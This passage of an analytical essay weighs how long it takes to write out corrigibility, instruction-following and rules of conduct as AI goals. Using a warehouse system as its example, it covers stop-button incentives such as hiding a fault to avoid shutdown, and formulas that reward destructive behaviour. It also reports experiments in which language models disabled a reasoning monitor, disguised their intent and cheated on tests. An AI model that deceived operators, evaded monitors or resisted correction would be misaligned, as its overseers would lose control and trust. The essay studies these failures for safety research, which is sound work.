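The tolerance also shrinks when the instructions are ambitious. If the manager tells the system to make the warehouse as profitable as possible over ten years without breaking the law, its planner will look for profitable plans near the limit of what the law allows. Carlsmith recognises that if one harmful plan is ruled out, the system may just choose the next one, and that even a system with excellent human scruples would have this problem if it had enough ways to gain power. He therefore relies partly on limiting the system's options.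 In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he describes the most fundamental problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". For example, a system could misread a thousand requests about pallets without much harm, then cause a disaster by accepting one impostor as its operator.

### What pretraining has already done

Some people who think scheming is very unlikely to arise by default give another reply to the charge of hidden complexity. They argue that following directions is a simple target for a pretrained model, because later training only has to connect the model's behaviour to a concept it already has, and developers can describe what they want in plain language from the start.

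On this view the concept doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose the warehouse system aims at its own slightly wrong idea of following instructions. If it has no separate idea of what its developers want, it can't fake obedience, because by its own understanding it is obeying. When the mistake lowers its reward, training corrects that idea, which is also its goal. If the system already had the goal of making paperclips, training could improve its understanding of instructions without changing that goal. So it matters whether the system understands instructions before it acquires long-term goals. Pretraining makes this order likely, since it gives the model little reason to sacrifice accuracy now for a later result.

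The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that no rival goal could fit a wide range of training tasks nearly perfectly. "Do what the evaluator will approve of" is an obvious candidate, and it is close to Christiano's human simulator. The argument excludes systems that pursue reward directly, so it is more a case against scheming than a case for instruction-following. It also applies only where pretraining data is plentiful. Much human writing is relevant to what a manager means by "clear aisle four", but far less would help a system control a robot's grip.

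Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposed a test of whether a pretrained concept of honesty would be enough. Researchers would train a model that already predicts English and French text to answer English questions about French grammar and the literal meanings of words. They would then ask it about a sentence's tone, which the model must understand to some extent because tone helps it predict the next word. Bilingual speakers can check whether its answers reflect that understanding. Christiano guessed that training on only two categories wouldn't be enough, and that penalising obviously implausible answers about tone would help. Even so, he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%.

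He also explained why success might not extend further. Honest answers to questions about French resemble things people have already written, while convincing nonsense about French is rarer, so pretraining could make honesty the easier policy to learn. That advantage may disappear for questions no human can answer, because no human text contains correct answers to them. The manager's everyday requests fall well within what people have written about, but a request to judge whether the company would want a ten-year plan too complicated for any person to check may not.

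## Writing out corrigibility in full

If no person can check a ten-year plan before the system starts on it, the operator needs a way to stop the system partway and change it. The corrigible goal covers this. By the frequency-based count, its seven concepts take 94 bits and the logic that joins them takes 32, for a total of 126 bits, compared with 92 for the instruction-following goal and 51 for the parcel goal.

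The lists of possible answers used to fill the gaps in the other two phrases were invented. We have better evidence for corrigibility, because several researchers have tried to write that goal out in mathematics and have published what went wrong.

### Adding a stop button to an outcome goal

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the word its technical meaning in *Corrigibility*. They describe a corrigible system as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it repairs or reports broken safety measures, and any new systems it builds are corrigible too. They then tried to secure one small part of this, shutdown, by adding it to an ordinary utility function (a score the system tries to make as high as possible on average).

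Their model has three steps. The system acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the system acts again. One function, U_N, scores normal work, which in the warehouse could be the number of parcels delivered. Another, U_S, scores shutting down. A function combining the two should make the system stop when someone presses the button, without giving it any reason to prevent or cause the press. It should also ensure that any successors the system builds obey the button. In all other respects, the system should maximise U_N.

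The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this as joining two utility functions with a switch. It is difficult to decide how many points shutting down should earn. Say the system expects to deliver 1,000 parcels if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that the manager will stop it. It can cut that chance to 5% by hiding a damaged rack from her, which takes effort that would otherwise deliver 10 parcels. If shutting down earns 600 points, the system averages 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 600 = 920 by being honest and 0.95 × 990 + 0.05 × 600 = 970.5 by hiding the rack. If shutting down earns 1,500 points, the system does better by provoking her into pressing the button, perhaps by driving robots at the staff. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that such results follow directly from maximising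 expected utility, without unusual assumptions about agents.

At 1,000 points neither trick pays, but the right figure changes whenever the system's prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, and an AI that was indifferent and so had no reason to go after either. Soares and colleagues use a version of this method. If somebody presses the button, the system gets U_S plus a correction:

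f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

Here a₁ is the system's first action, and E is the average score it expects after that action. The correction adds the score the system would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected score is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any score to change the chance of a shutdown.

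This has two bad side effects. Suppose the system is writing software for a new fleet of robots, and making them obey the stop button would delay one parcel. The system won't make them obey it. Robots that ignore the button lower its expected score for shutting down, but the correction makes up the loss, so only the delay affects its choice. Soares and colleagues prove that the system will sacrifice any amount of safe shutdown for any gain in normal work. They see a tension between two of their requirements, because a system that works exactly as if it had no button can't also spend effort on keeping the button effective.

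The system also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to press the button itself when things go badly. In their example, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A system that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the coin must have landed heads if the button stays unpressed. A warehouse system could likewise build a device that presses the button whenever a big order falls through. They think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but that the problem with successors is harder.

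The goal stays short, because the construction adds only a switch, a subtraction and two averages to the parcel goal, and the planner computes averages like these anyway. U_S could be long, however. Soares and colleagues assume it is available, though they admit this is unrealistic. For example, if the signal comes while a system is putting up a building, dropping the controls at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the half-finished building first could keep parts of the system running for days.

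They also reject the plainer approach of adding penalties for acts such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. A system with a reason to deceive would look for ways of influencing people that the definition of "deception" missed. The goal would presumably need another clause for every trick, so it would keep getting longer as the system became more capable.

### A short core that is hard to keep

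Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 work, holds two views of corrigibility that seem to conflict. One is that it may have a short core, a single deep idea that generates everything on the list, from shutdown to honesty. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains in Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate* that Yudkowsky calls finding this idea the hard problem of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues suggest what the idea might be when they wish for a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed.

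Yudkowsky also thinks corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it runs against what competent agents learn. Staying switched on and unchanged is useful for nearly every goal, so training that makes a system better at reaching goals in general also teaches it reasons to resist correction.

Both views can be true, because something can be easy to describe and hard to maintain, like a pencil balanced on its point. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares Yudkowsky's idea with rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that lead to the best results overall, even when breaking one would do more good. Someone who fully trusts their own judgement has no reason to keep such a rule, because choosing the best act each time does at least as well. To stay corrigible, a system would have to remain unsure about some parts of its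 own reasoning while becoming confident about many other things. Gillen notes that it is easy to write down a toy set of starting beliefs that never change on certain points, but building them into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

Gillen compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but have to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm in ten years. They can fix every leak they see, but they can't learn from the lake how the ship will handle the storm. Developers likewise test a system while it has little control and hasn't thought much about its own aims. Once they have removed all the visible faults, they have nothing left to learn from. Gillen considers this approach almost certain to fail once the system has helped to redesign itself. His estimate comes from working through hypothetical designs, and he admits that deliberately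 looking for flaws could bias it.

Harms sees a pressure in the other direction. An almost corrigible system should help its developers make it more corrigible, because being open to correction includes being open to that correction. He has since accepted that this argument overlooks a difficulty, because a small change to a network's weights may greatly change how corrigible it is. He doesn't claim to know which pressure is stronger. The goal takes the same number of bits to write out either way, so the dispute is about whether a system would keep the goal, not how simple the goal is.

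Some people take "anti-natural" to mean instead that the shortest mathematical statement of corrigibility is long. That would directly support the claim that outcome goals are simpler, but the main evidence that no short statement exists is that attempts to find one have failed. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, an earlier post by Rubi Hudson, uses the word for a property that a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly capture. In that sense, calling corrigibility anti-natural means only that it is a conduct goal, and its shortest statement could still be short or long.

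### The case for a simple concept

In 2024 Harms proposed training a system only to be corrigible, so that no other goal competes with corrigibility. The system would treat itself as a possibly faulty tool and try to keep the person in charge able to fix it. If someone asked it for coffee, it would check that the cup wouldn't burn them and that nobody else would mind, then fetch the coffee in a way they could easily follow and stop. Harms argues that obedience, openness about its own reasoning, and a preference for small, reversible actions all follow from this one aim, so the goal doesn't have to list them.

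The goal doesn't have to list human values either, because a corrigible system leaves judgements about them to its operator. Harms points out that these values include things like a love of blue skies and lazy afternoons, and that a system which misses some of them might leave them out of the future. He therefore thinks corrigibility is a much simpler goal than doing good.

But that is also true of some outcome goals. In Shapira's debate, Harms, a leading defender of the view that corrigibility is simple, calls making as much diamond as possible a simpler goal. He thinks corrigibility may still be easier to achieve, because a system that is close to corrigible might report its own flaws, but that is a point about training rather than the length of the goal's description.

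Gillen has trouble seeing the simple core, although he doesn't claim that corrigibility is more complex than the alternatives. In his notes for Shapira's debate, he objects that the word may cover so many different properties that it doesn't pick out any one of them. Harms shares the worry and suggests asking many people, or many AI systems, what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in a given situation, to see whether they agree. Agreement would suggest that a world model learned from human writing has a single entry for the concept, which one 16-bit pointer could reach. If there were several competing versions, specifying the right one would take only a few more bits, unless the world model lacked the version that developers need.

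### A formula for power

Harms also tried to write the core down as a formula. It measures the operator's power, meaning how much better things turn out, according to some set of values, when the operator acts on those values:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

- x is the situation, including how the AI system behaves.
- v and v′ are two sets of values that the operator might have. The formula draws them separately from a fixed distribution that favours simple values.
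- d is what happens if the operator's real values are v′ but the operator acts as someone with values v would.
- d′ is what happens if the operator's real values are v′ and the operator acts on them.
- v(d) and v(d′) are how good those results are according to v, and E takes the average over all the draws.

The first term is high if the system responds to the operator's actions, even when those actions don't match what the operator wants. The second is a baseline for how well v does when the operator's action has nothing to do with v.

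Harms illustrates the measure with a queen who gives pizza 80 points, cake 10 and broccoli −50, and who orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power over her diet is about 31 points. If they always obey, it is nearly 57. If they ignore her orders and read her body language instead, she gets pizza every night but her power is zero.

To turn this into a measure of corrigibility, Harms took the increase in power compared with a system that does nothing and multiplied it by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the more the system changes the operator's values. The measure fits on a few lines and would take roughly 240 bits, counting about ten concepts at 16 bits each and 20 operations at 4 bits each, but not the bracketing.

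In 2025 Harms described a serious flaw in this formula. In the first term, v and v′ are separate draws, so the operator's action usually doesn't match the operator's real values. In the second term, which is subtracted, they always match. A system can therefore raise its score by making the world terrible whenever the action and the values match, as long as it obeys when they don't. Real operators mostly act on their own values, so the system would obey in imagined cases and ruin the actual world.

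For example, suppose the manager is equally likely to want to clear the backlog, rest the crew or hold everything for an inspection. Getting her wish is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. An obedient system scores 1 on the first term. On the second it grants the wish v′, which matches v one time in three, so it scores 1/3. Her power is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Another system can tell what she really wants, and burns down the warehouse whenever her order matches what she wants. The fire is worth −1 whatever she wanted. This system's first term is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, but its second term is −1, so it scores 1/3 − (−1) = 4/3, twice as much as the obedient system. Multiplying by the penalty for changing her values may not help, because the fire can leave her wanting what she wanted before.

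Harms reports that none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to notice this, though few had examined the mathematics closely. He considered dropping the second term, which would remove the incentive to burn down the warehouse and shorten the formula. But a system given an unclear order would then have a reason to serve whatever values are most common, and might gather power until the order became clear. He also considered adding a third set of values, which would lengthen the formula and keep the minus sign. He concluded that the formula is best kept as a warning.

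We can learn little from this failure about how long a correct formula would be. The formula's length isn't an upper bound, because the formula defines something other than corrigibility. The failure also doesn't show that a correct formula must be longer, since there are 2^240 strings of 240 bits and researchers have tried only a handful of formulas. Short definitions can take a long time to find. Mathematicians used limits for more than a century before anyone wrote down the one-line definition that students now learn.

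The failures are still weak evidence that a correct formula is long, because if many short formulas worked, someone would probably have found one by now. They also show how hard it is to tell a good formula from a disastrous one by reading them. Harms always wanted developers to train on a carefully chosen set of examples rather than directly on his formula, because he trusts people to spot subtle resistance to correction in a concrete case. The goal might then be a pointer to a concept, and the examples would have to pick out the right concept.

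### The clause about manipulation

A system that can change what the manager wants can avoid correction without touching the stop button. The corrigible goal therefore needs a clause such as "without manipulating the operator". Pointers to "manipulate" and "operator", and two operations to attach them, add 40 bits and bring the total to about 166. But this estimate assumes the world model's concept of manipulation is the right one.

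The penalty in Harms's formula shows how hard it is to define the concept from scratch. It penalises any difference between the values the operator would probably have if the system acted and those she would probably have if it did nothing. This discourages the system from talking to her about the history of philosophy, because she might change her mind about something. It can also discourage the system from protecting her against other people's propaganda, because the propaganda would have changed her values if the system had done nothing. Harms thinks looking only at the present moment would help with propaganda, but he regards the measure as inadequate and doesn't know a better one.

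One reader objected that corrigibility was supposed to spare designers from understanding human values, but this definition depends on those values. Harms granted that the system needs at least a rough understanding of the operator's values to avoid disturbing them, but he distinguished this from requiring designers to supply that understanding in advance. The distinction seems right for description length, since the shared world model includes what the manager values.

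The goal still has to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. Another reader suggested allowing each request an ordinary amount of influence. If the manager asked the system to teach her philosophy, it could then change her views about as much as philosophy lessons usually do. Harms liked the idea but imagined a propagandist who offers resources to any system that gives its operator certain values. The system could take the deal and use its permitted influence to instill those values. So the goal would have to specify the kind of influence as well as the amount, and a description such as "the kind a good teacher has" again relies on human judgement.

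The clause also separates corrigibility from giving people what they want. On Monday the manager may want to enjoy exercise by Tuesday but not trust a machine to change her desires. Harms thinks a corrigible system should leave her desires alone, even if her distrust is unjustified. A system that gives her what she wants might change her desires anyway.

*Simplifying Corrigibility* tries to avoid the problem by reducing corrigibility to a single requirement, that the system doesn't resist changes to its goals. It treats manipulation as one of many drastic and permanent effects that an outcome goal could rank as bad. One commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether someone had manipulated him in 2032. The reply was that the system's actions should be kept small and reversible, but that the tools for this don't exist yet. The question seems hard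 to answer, because two histories can end in the same state even though only one involved manipulation.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) use five equations to define an objective that rewards a system for people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without modelling the goals they actually have. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice of eight goals gives 3 bits. The system still needs to predict how people would behave if they had each goal, so much of the length moves from the objective into the world model.

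Heitzig and Potham expect the objective to make systems corrigible as a side effect. The objective steers towards states in which people have more power, so it is an outcome goal meant to produce corrigible conduct. But a person's score is calculated by treating all their possible goals in the same way, whichever one they actually have, so talking the manager out of one goal and into another needn't lower the manager's score.

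### Corrigibility as an addition to another goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The paper calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no reason to avoid updates that come through designated channels. An update is a change to the system's goal, which can include a shutdown.

The method first lets the system refuse updates for free, by attaching a yes or no to each action. A system that can refuse for nothing has no reason to spend effort on disabling the stop button. The method then scores every action as if the system were going to refuse updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them:

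R_C(s, a, i) = Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δ × [i = accept].

Here s is the current state, a is the action and i is the system's response to updates. Q_G is the total future reward that the system expects under the original goal G, δ is the bonus, and the square bracket is 1 if the system accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. The system maximizes only this immediate score, so it has no incentive to protect its goal for the future.

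If going straight to work and refusing any stop would deliver 1,000 parcels, and disabling the button first would deliver 990, a bonus of 1 gives these scores:

| Action | Refuses updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to work | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Disable the button first | 990 | 991 |

The system starts work immediately and lets the manager stop it. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include a preference about which goal the system has. Under one further condition, the method doesn't reduce performance before someone requests an update.

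The added code is the same for every goal g, which suggests that

K(corrigible g) ≤ K(g) + c,

where c is the length of that code. If c were 200 bits, the corrigible version of the full 65-bit parcel goal would take at most 265 bits. For an acceptable outcome goal of 4 million bits, the increase would hardly matter. The inequality limits how much simpler the original goal can be, but it doesn't remove its advantage. If both versions fit the training data equally well, a simplicity bias may still favour the original.

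The new goal is a conduct goal because it scores an action when the system chooses it, before any results arrive. But until an update arrives, it favours the same actions as the original goal. If the parcel goal favours talking the manager into leasing a second warehouse, so does its corrigible version. The added code doesn't make the system keep her informed or avoid harm before she steps in, and Hudson leaves those requirements to the original goal.

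Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in gridworlds, simple games where an agent moves between squares. In one, the agent had to cross two squares that each shut it down 90% of the time, unless it first pressed a button to disable them. Only one square counted as a designated channel. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted designated shutdowns in 89% of runs in one set-up and 92% in another, close to the 90% chance of a shutdown. Under the other four training methods, agents accepted them in less than 10% of runs.

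In the other gridworld, agents collected fruit, and picking some of it triggered an update that made them pickier. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates, while agents with the transformed goal accepted about 98%. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well, but those agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for updates.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt also told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. When it gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, because the original goal was to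 pass the tests.

So current models can act on a written description of this goal, which suggests they already have most of the concepts it uses. This doesn't show that training would produce the goal. None of the three prompts simply asked the models to leave the monitor alone, and a prompt that did might have worked just as well.

### What the constant hides

The size of c depends heavily on two terms that the proofs take as given. One is "designated channel", which in the gridworld is a labelled square. In the warehouse, defining it means returning to the questions of who the operator is and what counts as an instruction, including what to do with a stop order that the manager gives under threat. Settling those questions took 6 bits, but only if the world model contained the answers.

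The other term is "update". In Hudson's model, the goal is a separate, labelled part of the state of the world, but a neural network has no such label. When developers retrain it on new examples, they may change its goal, its skills or both. A customer who talks it into a new way of handling complaints may also have changed its goal, and the definition needs to specify whether that counts as an update.

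The method also has gaps that a longer definition might have to fill. It gives the system no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when blocking them has no downside for it, so engineers have to make sure that there always is one. A further version covers successors by penalising actions that create incorrigible agents, but Hudson assumes a known list of such actions and doesn't define them in general. The requirement that the 2015 construction failed to meet therefore still needs a definition. A plain parcel goal needs none of these terms, so any length they add counts only against the corrigible version.

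The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that looks even shorter. As Hudson summarises it, the system compares only histories of the same length. It prefers a week with 1,000 deliveries to a week with 900, but has no preference between stopping after a week and running for a month, so it has no reason to give anything up to stay switched on. Adding the rule to the parcel goal takes pointers to "history" and "length" and a few operations, about 45 bits in total.

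Hudson objects that the rule can reduce performance and that it makes the system treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. When the system compares month-long histories, it considers only those in which it is still running at the end. If the manager orders a shutdown after a week and the order has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the system may plan as if the order were sure to fail.

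The word "length" also needs a definition, because it isn't obvious whether a system's history ends when the company pauses it, copies it to another machine or retrains it. If retraining doesn't count as an ending, the rule removes the system's reason to resist shutdown but not its reason to resist modification.

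## Writing out rules of conduct in full

Many rules of conduct are easier to write out than corrigibility because they apply to one action at a time. The frequency-based count gives 72 bits for the concepts in the norm on delivery dates and 26 bits for the logic joining them. The instruction to reject messages that break the norm adds 4 bits, for a total of 102, compared with 126 for the corrigible goal.

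The phrase "as many parcels delivered as possible" takes 51 bits, half as many as the rule. But the outcome goal that sounds like the rule, "as few false dates as possible", is no shorter than the rule. It takes 114 bits because it has to count messages, and so also needs the concept of number. The comparison isn't affected by the questions that both versions leave open, such as how sure the system must be that it will miss the date and whether a hint counts as giving one. The goal is 12 bits longer than the rule, but that difference is too small to rely on when the bit counts are so rough. The difference grows if the outcome goal has to permit and forbid exactly what the rule does.

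### Rules that a reward can't express

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually describe a task with a reward, a number the system receives at each step. The standard kind is a Markov reward, which depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if all the acceptable policies earn the same total and every other policy earns less.

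They prove that some tasks have no such reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses a different action in each state. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, the task becomes "take the same action in both states". Suppose a warehouse robot drives down aisle one and then aisle two, and may keep left or right as long as it picks the same side in both. Let L₁ be the reward for keeping left in aisle one, R₂ the reward for keeping right in aisle two, and so on. The acceptable routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. But

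(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂),

so the two acceptable routes can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states that a set of policies is the full set of best policies for some Markov reward only if we can list the permitted actions for each state separately and let a policy choose freely from each list. "Keep to one side" fails this condition because the right choice in aisle two depends on the choice in aisle one. A rule to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails, because always playing rock would score just as well.

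Such tasks don't seem rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, usually for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The theorem covers only one format for goals, though. If the state also recorded which side the robot last chose, a reward for choosing that side again would express the rule, and this takes only one extra bit of memory. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward made of several numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Markov rewards can also score actions, so the theorem doesn't show a weakness specific to outcome goals. But it does mean that a rule of a few words may have no equivalent in the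 format developers use most. If a goal's complexity were measured by the length of its reward function, such a rule would count as infinitely complex.

Abel and colleagues also give the example of a task that specifies what to do in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can express this task, because two policies that differ only in that state earn the same total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the two policies as interchangeable, since they lead to the same outcomes. A warehouse manager might disagree, because a system that would invent delivery dates in a flood is worse than one that wouldn't, even if the warehouse never floods and no record of the systems' results would show the difference.

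### Restating a duty as an outcome

Moral philosophers have a method for turning rules into outcome goals, called consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as taking a theory that isn't about promoting good outcomes and looking for a ranking of outcomes that gives the same (or nearly the same) verdicts in every possible world. Philosophers have mostly done this hoping to keep the idea that we should bring about the best outcome while avoiding the more shocking implications of utilitarianism.

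To match the date norm, the ranking has to take account of who gives a false date and when. "As few false dates as possible" allows the system to give one false date to stop a colleague from giving five, which the norm forbids. We can fix this by counting only the system's own false dates. To stop it from giving one today to avoid giving several next week, we also have to count only the ones it gives now. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that the method works by letting value vary with the agent and the time. For example, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. The paper grants the philosopher James Dreier's thesis that every plausible moral view has an equivalent of this kind, and Douglas Portmore has defended a version of the same programme.

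Adding "own" and "present" takes 31 bits. Both are common concepts at 10 bits each, and attaching them takes another 11 bits for two more operations and slightly more bracketing. The restated norm therefore takes 145 bits, compared with 102 for the rule. It also needs a clause to make one false date outweigh any number of parcels.

The rule can leave out both additions because the system applies it only to the message it is about to send. If the planner could only score whole futures, the rule would need them too, so most of the 43-bit gap comes from the choice of planner.

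The restated norm is also an outcome goal in name only, much like the utility function that scores a policy's own actions. Two systems with this goal in the same warehouse would rank the same futures differently, because each would prefer that the other give the false date.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the method has limits. He starts from the commitment to "maximizing the good", defines consequentialism precisely, and shows that several sorts of moral theory can't be recast to fit it. Dilemmas are an easy way to see why a set of rules might not fit. Suppose the company adds a second norm, that the system must always give a date to a customer who asks. During a strike the system expects to miss every date, so any answer breaks the first norm and silence breaks the second. Nothing the system could do is allowed under both norms. A system that picks the best outcome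 always has something it may do, because a ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top.

### "Don't do it" or "don't let it happen"

A system may be trained without ever being told a rule. Suppose the company only flags violations, and has so far flagged five messages in which the system gave a customer a false date. These flags fit both an act rule, "don't give false dates", and an outcome rule, "don't let customers end up with false dates". The system would break only the outcome rule if it failed to correct a colleague's mistake.

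People face the same problem when they learn moral rules from a few examples. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people solve it with the size principle, which also seems to play a part in how they learn words. Suppose one bag holds balls numbered 1 to 4 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 12. Someone draws five balls from one of the bags, putting each one back, and gets 3, 1, 4, 2 and 1. Either bag could have produced those numbers, but it would be an odd coincidence if they came from the bag of twelve.

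For a rule h that covers |h| kinds of violation, the probability of seeing n particular examples is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ,

assuming that each example is a random draw from the violations the rule covers. Say the act rule covers 4 kinds of case and the outcome rule covers those 4 and 8 more. The five flagged messages then have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the act rule and 1 in 248,832 under the outcome rule. This favours the act rule by 3⁵ = 243 to one, or about 8 bits.

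So if the outcome rule were 7 bits shorter, five examples would cancel its advantage. Each further example adds 1.6 bits in favor of the act rule. After 28 examples, the act rule would overcome a 43-bit disadvantage, the size of the gap between the full parcel goal and the full instruction-following goal.

The experiments suggest that people lean towards act rules. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, says that participants read examples of people breaking an unstated rule and then judged new cases. When every example had the form "X did something that caused this outcome", participants extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes of the same kind, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome.

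Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants inferred a rule was about acts after seeing a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. The size principle alone can't easily explain this, because with the sizes above one example favours the act rule by only 3 to 1. Participants must have started out expecting act rules. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from the rules they meet, most of which are about acts. From these rules people form an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules tend to be like. If nine in ten known rules are about acts, the odds of an act rule start at 9 to 1, and a single example raises them to 27 to 1.

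A language model might pick up the same expectation from human writing, though these experiments tested only people. If it did, the effect on a rule's length would be small. In a code that gives shorter codewords to more common things, marking a rule as an act rule would take 0.15 bits, and marking it as an outcome rule would take 3.3 bits.

### When the examples favour the outcome rule

A single example can undo the act rule's lead. If the company flags the system for staying silent while a colleague gives out a false date, the act rule can explain this only if the company sometimes flags messages by mistake. Suppose it does so once in a hundred times, and the mistakes fall evenly on the 8 kinds of case that only the outcome rule covers. The act rule then gives this example a probability of 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 12 under the outcome rule. This favors the outcome rule by 6 bits, almost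 as much as four ordinary examples favor the act rule.

The size principle also favours narrow rules whatever they are about. May's *Review of Nichols* mentions that Nichols uses it to explain parochial rules, such as a ban on stealing that protects only members of one's own community. Similarly, if every flagged message went to a customer, the system might learn that misleading suppliers is allowed. An outcome rule can also be narrower than a conduct rule. "Don't let the hospital's order be late" covers fewer cases than "don't leave the loading bay unattended", so examples that fit both would favour the rule about the hospital's order.

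A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes someone picks the examples because they are violations. If the company instead picks messages at random and labels each one allowed or forbidden, five forbidden messages that fit both rules favour neither, and the company would have to include cases on which the rules disagree. Pretraining is probably closer to what the formula assumes, since people choose what to complain about in writing. Reinforcement learning looks more like labelling random messages, because the system produces the behaviour and the developers score it. There the size principle gives a conduct goal little help, and the company has to test the system on a colleague's false dates to find out which rule it has learned.

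### Exceptions

So far the date norm has been a single sentence, but any sensible person would make exceptions to it. A customer may ask the system to tell her husband the wrong day so that his present stays a surprise. A violent ex-partner may ring to find out when a customer will be at home to sign for a parcel. The company may want to send an obviously false date to check that the messaging software works. At 10 or 16 bits a concept, each exception adds perhaps 50 bits, so twenty exceptions would add 1,000 bits, about ten times the length of the original norm.

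The philosopher John McDowell holds that good conduct can't be codified at all. However carefully someone writes the principles, he argues, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong to a person of good character. If he is right, the list of exceptions to the principles has no end, and no one could write out the goal of behaving well in full.

This doesn't make such goals infinitely long when they are written as programs. A trained network has a finite number of weights, so if it can tell good conduct from bad in every case it meets, some finite program can do the same. That program might be as large as the network, so the upper bound is enormous. But McDowell's argument is about principles that someone could state, and a goal can use a pointer to the world model instead. If the world model has learned to recognise what a decent person would object to, the rule can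 end with "unless no decent person would object", which takes a few dozen bits. Some developers go further and replace the rules with a persona.

The argument also applies to goals about acceptable outcomes, since anyone who can't write down which actions are acceptable will have the same trouble writing down which futures are. The rule "never give a date you expect to miss" is still short if it has no exceptions, but it is worse than the version with exceptions.

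Training may leave out the rarer exceptions. If an exception takes 50 bits to specify and getting it wrong adds 10 bits of prediction loss each time, including it reduces the total only after more than five such cases, or more than five million messages if the situation arises once in a million. A simplicity bias could therefore produce a crude version of the norm without pushing the system towards an outcome goal.

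### Two published rule books

Two AI companies have published long documents describing the conduct they want from their models, and these give some idea of how much text a usable set of rules takes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the January 2026 version at over 35,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. At a little over four characters per token, that is roughly 150,000 characters. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT, runs to about 240,000 characters.

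Compressed English takes roughly one bit per character, so the constitution comes to about 150,000 bits and the Model Spec to about 240,000. Both are thousands of times longer than the full parcel goal, which takes 65 bits. But both companies wrote these documents to make a system acceptable to the public, so it is fairer to compare them with the illustrative 4 million bits for an acceptable outcome goal. That figure may be far too high, and nobody has shown that a very capable system would be safe if it followed either document perfectly.

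A document's length is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the conduct it sets out, and much of the text in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec serves other purposes. The constitution includes the thinking behind Anthropic's requests, and the announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes it as containing a thorough explanation of the company's intentions. The Model Spec contains commentary for human readers and many defaults that users can override. OpenAI accepts that a model could in theory work out some of these defaults from the higher-level principles, but considers this impractical to do on the fly and wants people to be able to predict the model's behaviour. Description length doesn't count the time it takes to work something out, so a default that follows from a principle adds nothing to the shortest description.

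Worked examples may also add less information than you would expect from their length. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec have overdetermined answers and fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If a reader could have predicted the answer without the example, the example adds almost no information about the rule.

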